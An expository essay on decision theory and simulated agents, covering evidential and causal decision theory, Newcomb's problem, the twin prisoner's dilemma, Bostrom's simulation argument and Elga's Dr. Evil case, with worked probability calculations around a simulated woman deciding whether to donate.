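# Non-causal decision theory and simulated agents: does a choice made in a simulation count as a choice in the base universe?

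## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Most of its problems concern what an act will cause. A smaller and more contentious group concerns agents whose choices are correlated although neither influences the other. The purest examples involve copies, meaning two people or two programs that reason in the same way about the same facts. Computer simulation makes these cases odder, because the copy and the original may not even be in the same universe.

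Suppose a woman named Mara lives in a simulation. The computers that run it are in the base universe, meaning the unsimulated world, and Mara is a copy of someone there, her original. One evening Mara gets a letter asking for $1,000 for famine relief, and she donates. Her original gets the same letter in the same circumstances. No signal leaves the computers, and the original may have died centuries before anyone built them. But if Mara is an exact copy, meaning an agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs and so always produces the same output, then the original also donates, or did so in the past.

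In what sense does Mara's choice settle the original's? Her choice is at least excellent evidence of the original's, since anyone who watched her decide could tell what the original did, but it does not cause the original's choice. Some philosophers think the two are more closely connected, because a single calculation produces both choices and whoever works through it decides, in a way, for both. The answer matters to Mara if she cares about hungry people in the base universe, because only the original's money can reach them.

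### What a simulation of a person has to get right

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) assumed that a mind need not run on neurons. On this assumption, a computer that replicated the structure of a brain's computations finely enough, perhaps synapse by synapse, would have conscious experiences. The assumption is common in the philosophy of mind, though some philosophers reject it. It does not settle what a simulation must be faithful to, and three different requirements are easily confused.

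One standard, which Bostrom used, is that the simulation must feel real from inside. This is lenient, because it requires only that the inhabitants not notice any irregularities. The simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant spots an anomaly, the simulators can edit her brain or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again. Bostrom also considered selective simulations, in which only one person or a small group has a full mind and everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated in just enough detail to avoid suspicion.

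A second demand is that the simulation reproduce history. Bostrom's term "ancestor-simulation" suggests this, since it refers to a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. But a simulation could reproduce the wars, elections and harvests accurately and still contain mostly invented private lives.

The third demand is that the simulation reproduce a person's choices. The useful account of this predates the simulation argument. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) imagined someone making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament, and watching what it did. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. A perfect replica only has to match him "in the respects relevant to my decision". The beads could therefore meet this demand in full, even though presumably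 nothing feels real to them and they have no history to speak of. Conversely, a simulation could feel entirely real to a population of invented people without reproducing anyone's choices, because none of them has an original.

Mara's case depends on the third demand. The best-known argument that people might actually be in her position depends on the first.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's argument starts from computing power. He estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built with technology engineers can already describe, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A technologically mature ("posthuman") civilisation could therefore run a huge number of ancestor-simulations with a small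 fraction of its resources.

Now let *p* be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach that stage, *i* the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *n* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction *F* of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

F = (p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1)

Because *n* is so large, *F* comes out close to 1 unless *p* or *i* is tiny. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand takes an interest, and each of those runs a billion simulations, the product is 1,000 and *F* is about 99.9%. So at least one of three things must hold:

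1. Almost no civilisations at the human level reach technological maturity.
2. Almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

Bostrom added a "bland indifference principle" to get from the third alternative to a belief about oneself. If someone knows that a fraction *x* of such people are simulated, and has no evidence about whether she is one of them, she should assign probability *x* to being simulated. He compared this to a stretch of junk DNA with no noticeable effects. If *x*% of the population carries it, an untested person should put her own chance of carrying it at *x*%.

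*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) illustrates a known gap in the formula with two civilisations. One has ten people and later simulates a thousand populations of ten; the other has a billion people and simulates nobody. The formula implies that 500/501 of all people are simulated, but the true fraction is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author published a correction in 2011, and few people regard the gap as fatal.

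In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, and Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability", with no figure. Bostrom never concluded that we are probably simulated, but Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Thomas's reasoning is that the *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in worlds like ours, assuming that we are unsimulated, is high, and that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high as that ratio. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million simulated people for each unsimulated one makes the expected ratio at least ten thousand to one. Carlsmith, replying to an earlier draft, holds that nobody is forced to accept Thomas's near-certainty, but defends a version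 of Bostrom's argument that needs no forecast about computing power.

Even if Thomas is right, a simulated reader of the argument might not have an original. Thomas counts everyone who lives on a minor variant of twenty-first-century Earth, and such a variant could easily contain a Mara who never existed in the base universe, or who was rather different there. How likely someone is to be simulated is therefore a separate question from how well their choices match somebody else's.

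### Expected utility and two readings of "if"

Working out what Mara should do, given that she has an original, requires expected utility, the standard tool of decision theory. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The difficulty is choosing which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed fact when studying makes it more probable. The weights have to be the probabilities of each state of the world *if* he does the act, and the two main theories interpret that "if" differently.

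Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. Writing A for an act, S for a state of the world and U for the value of an outcome, and summing over all the states:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. In words, the agent should choose the act that would give her the highest expected value if she learned that she had chosen it.

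This handles the student well. But conditional probabilities also pick up connections that involve no influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, although the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) removes such connections from the weights. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in print six years later, the formula becomes

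EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

where "A > S" abbreviates "if A were performed, S would obtain". When the act has no influence on the state, this probability is simply the probability of S, whichever act the agent is considering. Lewis later reached the same verdicts by another route. He let each K be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts, and took the average over those hypotheses:

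EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

On any of these versions, the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. CDT and EDT agree on nearly all everyday decisions. They disagree when an act is good evidence of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made this disagreement famous, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. She knows what each box might hold, and she knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

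| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. So under EDT, taking one box is the better choice.

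Under CDT, the forecast is a fact about the past, so its probability is the same whichever act the agent chooses. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000. If she thinks the chance is 1%, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever probability she starts from, so CDT recommends it.

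People who take one box point out that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT accept this but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can also agree that a rational person who expected the problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, so that the predictor would detect it. They can still maintain that taking only one box, once the boxes are in place, forgoes $1,000.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

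In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or decline it. If one declines, the other receives $1,000,000.

| | Twin declines | Twin takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Player declines | $1,000,000 each | player $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Player takes the $1,000 | player $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

If the players are strangers with nothing in common, both theories recommend taking the $1,000. If they are psychological twins who think alike and know it, EDT recommends declining, because a player who declines learns that her twin very probably declines too. CDT still recommends taking the money, because her twin's decision does not depend causally on hers and the extra $1,000 is available either way.

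The player's own winnings in this table are the same as in Newcomb's, and Lewis argued that the two puzzles are one. Nobody in Newcomb's problem has to form a belief about the agent. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result *could* support a prediction, and the process may run before, during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it. The best such process is simulation, so let the million depend on whether a replica of the agent leaves the thousand. But another person in the same predicament is already a replica of sorts. Put the fellow prisoner in that role and Newcomb's problem has become the prisoner's dilemma. (How good the replica must be before the theories disagree is a question of its own; Lewis thought a poor one would do.)

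Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the players were or how certain they were of deciding alike. This CDT verdict is hardest to defend when the players are exact copies, because the two cells of the table in which they act differently cannot occur. Some philosophers conclude that the real choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article answers that a player who declined still *would have* done better by taking the money. Much of the later dispute is about whether a comparison with an impossible outcome should carry any weight.

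### Mara's choice again

The famine letter can also fit this table. Suppose Mara is convinced that she is the simulated one and that the famine in her world has no real victims, so her $1,000 would feed nobody. (If the match is exact, the original must mistakenly believe the same about herself. Neither woman can tell from her evidence which of the two she is, which raises a separate problem.) Suppose also that Mara values the effect of the original's gift in the base universe at $1,000,000 and gives no weight to the original's own bank balance. She can then keep or give away $1,000, while the $1,000,000 depends on a decision she cannot cause. CDT implies that she should keep her money, while EDT implies that she should give it away, even though this would have no effect in her own world, because her giving is the best possible evidence that people in the base universe will be fed.

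Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), which are more recent, can also favour giving, but for a different reason. Under these theories, Mara chooses an output, or a general policy, for a procedure that the original also runs.

The literature divides on two questions. The first is whether any of this counts as control. A defender of CDT can grant every fact about the mirroring and still hold that Mara merely discovers what the original does. The second is what happens when the mirroring is imperfect. Simulators who only need Mara to notice nothing odd have no particular reason to reproduce her generosity accurately, so they may produce a near-copy, whose procedure or inputs resemble the original's without being identical. If a different breakfast or a slightly coarser model of a synapse would have made Mara throw the letter away, it is far from obvious how much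 her decision to give is still connected to the original's.

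## Imperfect predictors and imperfect replicas, 1969 to 1985

Philosophers dealt with inexact copies long before anyone asked what a simulation that uses little computing power would leave out. The predictor in Nozick's 1969 paper is fallible. It has often correctly predicted the agent's choices and other people's, so she has great confidence in it, but Nozick says only that it will "almost certainly" be right again.

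The paper set two principles of choice against each other. One was Richard Jeffrey's expected utility theory, a form of EDT. *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells, says that most philosophers knew Jeffrey's theory at the time. The other principle was dominance, the rule that if one act turns out better than another in every possible state of the world, the agent should choose it. Dominance favours taking both boxes.

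By 1974, readers of *Scientific American* had worked out how accurate the predictor must be for the two principles to conflict. Martin Gardner had described Newcomb's problem in the magazine in 1973, and Nozick agreed to read the more than 650 pages of letters that followed. Gardner printed Nozick's comments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Many of the one-boxers had calculated the expected values and found that they should take one box if the predictor was right with a probability of at least 0.5005.

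### How good a copy EDT needs

That figure is easy to derive from the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Let *a* be the probability that the twin declines the $1,000 given that the player declines it, and *b* the probability that the twin declines given that the player takes it. Under EDT, the two acts are worth:

Declining: a × $1,000,000

Taking: b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Declining is better when (a − b) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so a − b must exceed 0.001. The *dependence gap*, a − b, is the probability that the other agent does something given that I do it, minus the probability that it does so given that I do not. If the twin matches the player with probability *p* whichever act she chooses, then *a* is p, *b* is 1 − p, and the gap is 2p − 1. This exceeds 0.001 when p exceeds 0.5005.

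Lewis reached the same figure for replicas in 1979, without assuming that they are equally accurate whether the agent takes the thousand or declines it. He averaged the probability that the replica matches the agent given that she takes the thousand and the probability that it matches her given that she declines. He showed that the theories disagree when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This is equivalent to a dependence gap greater than *r*. Lewis concluded that "some very imperfect and very unreliable replica" is enough for a genuine Newcomb problem, and that another person in the same predicament, though probably not much of a replica, may well be good enough.

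The standard is so low because the stakes are so lopsided. A twin who matches the player 51% of the time is barely better than a coin, but the gap is 0.02, and a 0.02 greater chance of $1,000,000 is worth $20,000. Giving up $1,000 for that is a bargain by EDT's lights. The bargain gets worse as the sure reward approaches the size of the uncertain one:

| Sure reward, against a possible $1,000,000 | Dependence gap must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
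|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| $10,000 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 75% |
| $900,000 | 0.9 | 95% |

If both amounts are $1,000,000, even a perfect copy gives the player no reason to decline the guaranteed one. These figures also assume that value is proportional to money. Someone who badly needs the first thousand dollars and would gain little from the last few hundred thousand should require a better copy before declining.

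In Mara's case, the stakes depend on what she values. If she values the effect of the original's gift at $1,000,000, EDT recommends giving even when the simulation captures her character very crudely. If she values it at $2,000, the gap has to exceed 0.5, so her choice must match the original's more than 75% of the time.

The low threshold also helps Lewis answer a later objection. José Luis Bermúdez argued that the beliefs that give Newcomb's problem its force conflict with those that make a prisoner's dilemma. A player who is sure that her partner will choose as she does rules out the two mixed outcomes, so she no longer faces a dilemma with four outcomes. Céspedes defends Lewis against this objection in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013). Even if the objection holds for perfect replicas, it has little force at an accuracy of 51%, because all four outcomes are possible and the theories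 still disagree.

### Why fidelity makes no difference to CDT

CDT's calculation doesn't use the twin's accuracy, and it puts taking the money $1,000 ahead here, as in Newcomb's problem. As the player notices which way she is leaning, she may well revise her estimate of what her twin will do, since a twin probably leans the same way. But CDT uses the revised estimate for both acts, so the $1,000 difference remains.

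This assumes, as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) spells out for Newcomb's problem, that a free decision is counterfactually independent of anything that does not lie in its future. Improving the predictor does not weaken the assumption, because it concerns what the decision can affect, not how well somebody can foresee it.

Lewis would take the thousand even against a perfect replica. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis's own points weighed against this choice. Leslie imagined having a double in the other half of the universe who must do whatever he does. If Leslie wanted a bird killed there, he could bring it about by throwing a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that, although it is not true causation, it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

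A causalist can accept the guarantee and still deny that it gives Leslie a reason to throw. Leslie's argument also depends on the double being exact. If the double is inexact, throwing a stone guarantees nothing in the other half, and the connection is only probabilistic, of the sort that the dependence gap measures.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperation on a different basis in *Metamagical Themas*. The book reprints his June 1983 magazine column, for which he had asked twenty friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by telephone. Each friend made one choice, which applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would make $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if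 everyone defected.

Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the right move, it settles it the same way for every competent reasoner. He compared this to arithmetic, where a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, although neither influences the other. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what the boy's envelope has contained all along, without imagining that his answer has changed. Similarly, a player who follows the argument through should conclude that the other rational players have too. Either everyone then cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19, so cooperating is better. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they reason like this and count on each other to do so.

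Fourteen of the friends defected and made $43 each, and six cooperated and made $15 each. Some of those who cooperated did so for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

The defectors may not have been making a mistake by EDT's standards. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value only if the probability p that each opponent matches the player's choice is above 5/7, or about 71%, because 3p has to exceed 5(1 − p) + p. A player who merely thinks of herself as typical may fall short of that. Suppose she has no idea what proportion of people like her cooperate, and considers every proportion equally likely. Given her own cooperation, the chance that a given opponent cooperates is two-thirds, and given her defection it is one-third. She can therefore expect $2.00 per opponent from cooperating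 and about $2.33 from defecting. The difference of one-third between those two probabilities would be far more than enough to favor cooperating at Lewis's stakes, but it is too small at Hofstadter's.

Hofstadter would have said that this player had missed the point, because his own argument rested on the universality of reason, not on statistics about people. Superrationality is therefore an ancestor of later theories in which an agent chooses the output of a shared procedure. It was never a full theory, though. As Demski notes, Hofstadter worked from specific examples, and readers have had to infer the principle, which is roughly to reason as if one controlled the other player's policy in a symmetric game.

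Hofstadter also saw that near-copies might have trouble cooperating. In a game suggested by the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected value if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 89% likely to refrain.

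That seems easy enough, until a player notices that she is wavering slightly. If the others resemble her, they are noticing the same thing in themselves. The worry reinforces itself until pushing looks like the only sensible act. Hofstadter named this "reverberant doubt". Exact copies would not face this problem, because either all of them would push or none would. Near-copies are similar enough to share the doubt, but some may act on it while others do not.

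### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

EDT treats a correlation as a reason to act, and Nozick gave an example in which this seems crazy. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for a disease that kills people in their mid-thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that going to graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he becomes a professional baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the identity of the man's father was settled long ago.

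The version that became standard is the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer, and it also makes people inclined to smoke. If smoking is worth $1,000 to someone and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, then EDT, applied naively, tells her to abstain whenever smokers are more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to have the lesion than abstainers. Hardly anyone finds this sensible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), describe how causalists use the case: an agent cannot remove the lesion by abstaining, and she cannot fill the opaque box by leaving the $1,000 behind, so abstaining and one-boxing are irrational for the same reason. (Their own theory rejects the analogy, and recommends smoking in the one case and taking one box in the other.)

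Nozick himself warned against resting too much on such parallels, since whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult might also justify a different verdict. The best-known reply on behalf of EDT is that it does not recommend abstaining in the first place. Eells developed this reply, the *tickle defence*, in the early 1980s. Suppose the lesion produces an urge to smoke, a "tickle" that the agent can feel. Once she has noticed the urge, she has the bad news already. Among people with the same urge, those who light up are no likelier to have the lesion than those who resist:

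P(lesion | urge and smokes) = P(lesion | urge and abstains)

The urge *screens off* the act from the lesion, meaning that once she knows about the urge, the act carries no further information about the lesion. The dependence gap is therefore zero, and EDT recommends smoking if she enjoys it. In Eells's version, the same result follows without a literal tickle if the lesion influences choices only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are. Nozick had come close to this in a note to the 1969 paper, where he conceded that *preferring* the academic life should be as strong evidence of the gene as choosing it.

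Screening off can remove the dependence gap even when copies still match very well. For example, twins might share a temperament that is equally likely to be cooperative or selfish. A cooperative twin declines the $1,000 with probability 95%, and a selfish twin does so with probability 5%. Their lapses are independent of each other, and could come from random noise inside a simulated brain, for instance. The twins' *match rate*, the probability that they make the same choice, is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%.

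A player who does not know her own temperament learns a lot from her choice. Her twin declines with probability 0.905 if she declines and 0.095 if she takes the money, a gap of 0.81, so EDT strongly favours declining. If she discovers before choosing that she is the cooperative sort, her twin will decline with probability 0.95 whatever she does. The match rate is still 90.5%, but the gap is zero. Declining is then worth $950,000 and taking the money $951,000, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking the money.

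If the twins are exact copies running the same procedure on the same inputs, however, any lapse by one is also a lapse by the other. The player cannot work out from their shared temperament how she will decide in this particular case. Only the decision itself reveals that, so the gap is still 1 as long as she has not yet foreseen her decision.

How far the defence reaches therefore depends on where the correlation comes from and how well agents know themselves. Eells thought that it extended to Newcomb's problem, so that a reflective follower of EDT would take both boxes. Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT at book length in 2014, accepted the defence for medical cases like the lesion but still favoured taking one box. Ahmed's view is stronger, at least when the predictor simulates the agent's whole deliberation, because such a simulation can reflect facts about her that she does not know until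 she decides. But if a crude simulation of Mara reproduces little beyond her original's general kindness, and Mara already knows that she is kind, she may have learned nearly everything about the original's choice before she opens her chequebook.

### A bet against causal decision theory

The tickle defence answers an objection to EDT. A recent objection to CDT also involves an imperfect predictor. Causalists are not persuaded by one-boxers' winnings, so in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which an agent who follows CDT could keep all her money but makes a choice that loses some of it.

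In their case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both parties believe her prediction is 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he should expect to get back $0.75 for his dollar. Under EDT, he should take neither box.

Under CDT, he has to use the probabilities he held before taking his own choice into account. The seller predicted that he would take the first box, the second box or neither, so at least one box must contain money. The probabilities that the boxes are full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of being full. By these probabilities, that box is worth at least $1.50, so under CDT he should buy it. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that it is probably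 empty.

The seller can also profit if she is right only 55% of the time, rather than 75%, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT still recommends buying, because half of $2.10 is more than a dollar, but the buyer loses about five cents on average. The seller could therefore use a fairly poor replica of the buyer to make her predictions.

A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT, buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT he pays on Monday. He loses $0.20, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

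One causalist reply is that a rational choice has to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it must still look best once the agent knows he has made it. None of the three options passes this test. If the buyer learns that he is taking one box, the other looks better, and if he learns that he is taking neither, both boxes look full. But he could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot foresee the toss, each box has an even chance of containing the $3, and he makes $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, and then no option is ratifiable. They add that a theory of rational choice should give guidance to agents who cannot make themselves unpredictable, such as a deterministic program whose code the seller has read.

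Another reply concedes more and seems to work better. The buyer has little basis for assigning an exact probability to a given box being full, so he might consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. Each box is probably empty on some assignment within the range, so he buys neither. The same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this reply but regard it as a substantial change to CDT. A causalist who adopts this rule can turn down the seller's boxes and still take the $1,000 against a twin, however faithful the twin is.

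## Deciding when you may be the simulated one, 2001 to 2006

All of these verdicts assume that the player knows which of the two she is. CDT tells her to ignore her twin because nothing she does in her own room has any effect in the other. But if the twin is a copy inside a good enough computer simulation, both have the same memories and see the same room, and neither can tell whether she is the original or the copy. An agent has *self-locating uncertainty* when she doesn't know which of several agents with the same evidence she is.

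An agent in this position can decide without a new decision theory. She can work out what her act would cause if she were the original and if she were the copy, then weight each result by its probability.

### Hanson's advice

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, applied this method to everyday life after reading an early version of Bostrom's argument. If few simulations run through all of history, someone who may be in one should expect her world to end sooner and live more for today. If simulators save computing power by filling distant places with crude stand-ins, she should care less about strangers. If they run simulations for fun, she should be entertaining and keep the famous people around her happy, since a visitor from outside might be playing one of them. Hanson imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, run for one night so that a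 guest from the future can attend. The simulated guests have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation will end before they retire and doesn't include Ethiopia.

When Hanson shared the essay on a mailing list, Hal Finney objected that such speculation depends too much on what the simulators want. The essay infers their motives from the simulations people make now, which are weak evidence about a posthuman civilisation. Its averaging is sound, though, and often allows for more generosity than Hanson's summary suggests.

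Suppose Mara is now unsure whether she is the original or the copy. Her $1,000 feeds real people only if she is the original. If she values that result at $1,000,000 and thinks the odds are even, giving is worth $500,000 to her, so CDT recommends it. CDT would recommend keeping the money only if she were more than 99.9% sure of being the copy. Hanson's discount matters when the value of the result is closer to the cost of the gift. At even odds, a gift whose effect she values at $1,500 is worth only $750 to her, less than the $1,000 it costs.

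Mara's only reason to give here is the chance that she is the original. If she is the copy, her gift causes nothing in the base universe, and under CDT the fact that the original gives too is no reason for her to give. Hanson also counted only effects. He wrote that if every simulation reproduced human history exactly, the possibility of being in one would matter only to people who want to influence "real" history or be well thought of by real people. He added that they would find this harder than it seems, because they could do it only by influencing whoever was watching. Leslie, who thought he could get a bird killed in the other half of the universe by throwing a stone in this one, would have said that exact reproduction makes it easy to influence real history.

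### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Hanson did not say how likely a person is to be simulated. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga defended an exact answer for a person who knows she has a duplicate.

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never issues false or misleading messages. The Force writes that it has just created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does what corresponds to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, but otherwise it will torture him.

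Before the message came, Dr. Evil might have resolved to ignore any such threat, since he was sure who he was and did not care what happened to duplicates. Elga argued that he can't remain sure after reading the message. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does Dup, whose memories mislead him about who he is. Elga compared this to a man locked in the boot of his car who knows he will wake briefly at 1:00, forget it, and wake again at 2:00. When he wakes with no memory of having woken before, he shouldn't conclude that it is 1:00.

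Elga's general principle is that an agent should give equal probability to any two subjectively indistinguishable predicaments in the same possible world. Without the restriction to one world, everyone would have to consider being a lone brain in a vat as likely as leading an ordinary life, which Elga called absurd. Dr. Evil and Dup exist in the same world, so each should think it 50% likely that he is Dup.

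The argument for exactly 50% uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no bearing on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states, and Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. Given that he is Al, the probability of heads is still 10%.
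3. Given that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads is again 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al", and the third implies the same of "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a total probability of 90%, each has 45%. "Heads and Al" has a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's probability of being Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

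The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagined that the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate in a coma if the coin lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has exactly the information that the third claim describes. Someone would wake in this state however the coin landed, so Elga thought that waking was no evidence about the toss.

At even odds, Dr. Evil should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans, and Elga concluded that he should. But Elga was uncomfortable that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same subjective state as him, that would be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could reply with thousands of brains that it would torture for *not* surrendering, and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who could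 make more brains.

### Whether the odds are really even

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepted that Dr. Evil has no reason to favour one hypothesis over the other, but denied that this makes the probability of each 50%. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same exact probability, but someone wondering about a war decades from now does not know enough to give any exact figure. Weatherson thought that a person who may be a duplicate also knows too little to give one. Treating the two hypotheses alike requires only that the same range of probabilities apply to both, such as 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%.

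Weatherson therefore rejected Elga's verdict on the coma case. When Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no exact probability for being Al, he no longer has one for heads. Weatherson compared this to a gambler who rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. His neighbour Jane, who knows nothing about horses, gives each number on the die a probability of one in six. When she hears him celebrating, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Since she has no exact probability for horse 2 winning, she no longer has one for the die landing on 2. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object to the same step for a different reason, arguing that it is circular because Elga's treatment of the coma case is justified only if one already accepts the indifference principle.

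Weatherson also imagined infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number. By Elga's principle, someone who may be any of them must give every number a probability of zero, even though she is certain that she has one of them. This violates a standard axiom of probability theory, but some theorists reject that axiom.

These objections matter for Dr. Evil's decision. If his probability of being Dup could be as low as 20%, surrender is better across the whole range of probabilities only if torture is more than four times as bad as giving up his plans. The exact probability matters much less in Newcomb's problem because the stakes are so unequal.

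### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), would have found the case for taking both boxes convincing, except that philosophers seemed to have overlooked the question of how the predictor makes its predictions. Neal thought that predicting people's choices with great accuracy would require measuring their brains and simulating them in detail. If a good enough simulation is conscious, the person looking at the boxes can't tell whether she is inside one. Neal had presented the idea twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached it independently in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005).

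On this account, the predictor scans the agent, runs the simulation, sees which boxes the simulated agent takes, and fills the real opaque box accordingly. The original agent chooses only after that. If the agent is the simulation, she chooses before the box is filled, and her choice affects its contents by ordinary causation. Mara's choice has no such effect, because nobody in the base universe acts on what she does.

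Let *q* be the agent's probability of being the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about how much money the original gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the original to find $1,000,000 that would otherwise not be there. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

This holds when *q* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Elga's 50% is far more than enough, and so is every value in Weatherson's range of 20% to 80%. (A range that goes all the way down to zero would leave the matter open.)

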